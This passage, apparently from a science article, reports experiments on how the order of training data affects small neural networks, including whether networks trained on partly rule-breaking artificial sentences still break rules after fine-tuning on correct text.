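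Only 22 of the 100 evenly trained networks learned both tasks well enough to include in the comparison, and the uneven schedule gave the networks more practice on one task overall. A second experiment avoided most of this imbalance. Bruijns and colleagues trained networks on artificial sentences, some of which broke a set of rules, and either kept the share of rule-breaking sentences at 40% or raised it steadily from 5% to 80%. After fine-tuning on correct sentences alone, both kinds of network wrote almost entirely correct text. But when a prompt called for one of the rules, the networks that had seen mostly correct sentences first were less likely to break it. These networks are tiny, and a large language model learns thousands of overlapping tasks at once, so it isn't clear that a developer could separate them by changing the order of the data.
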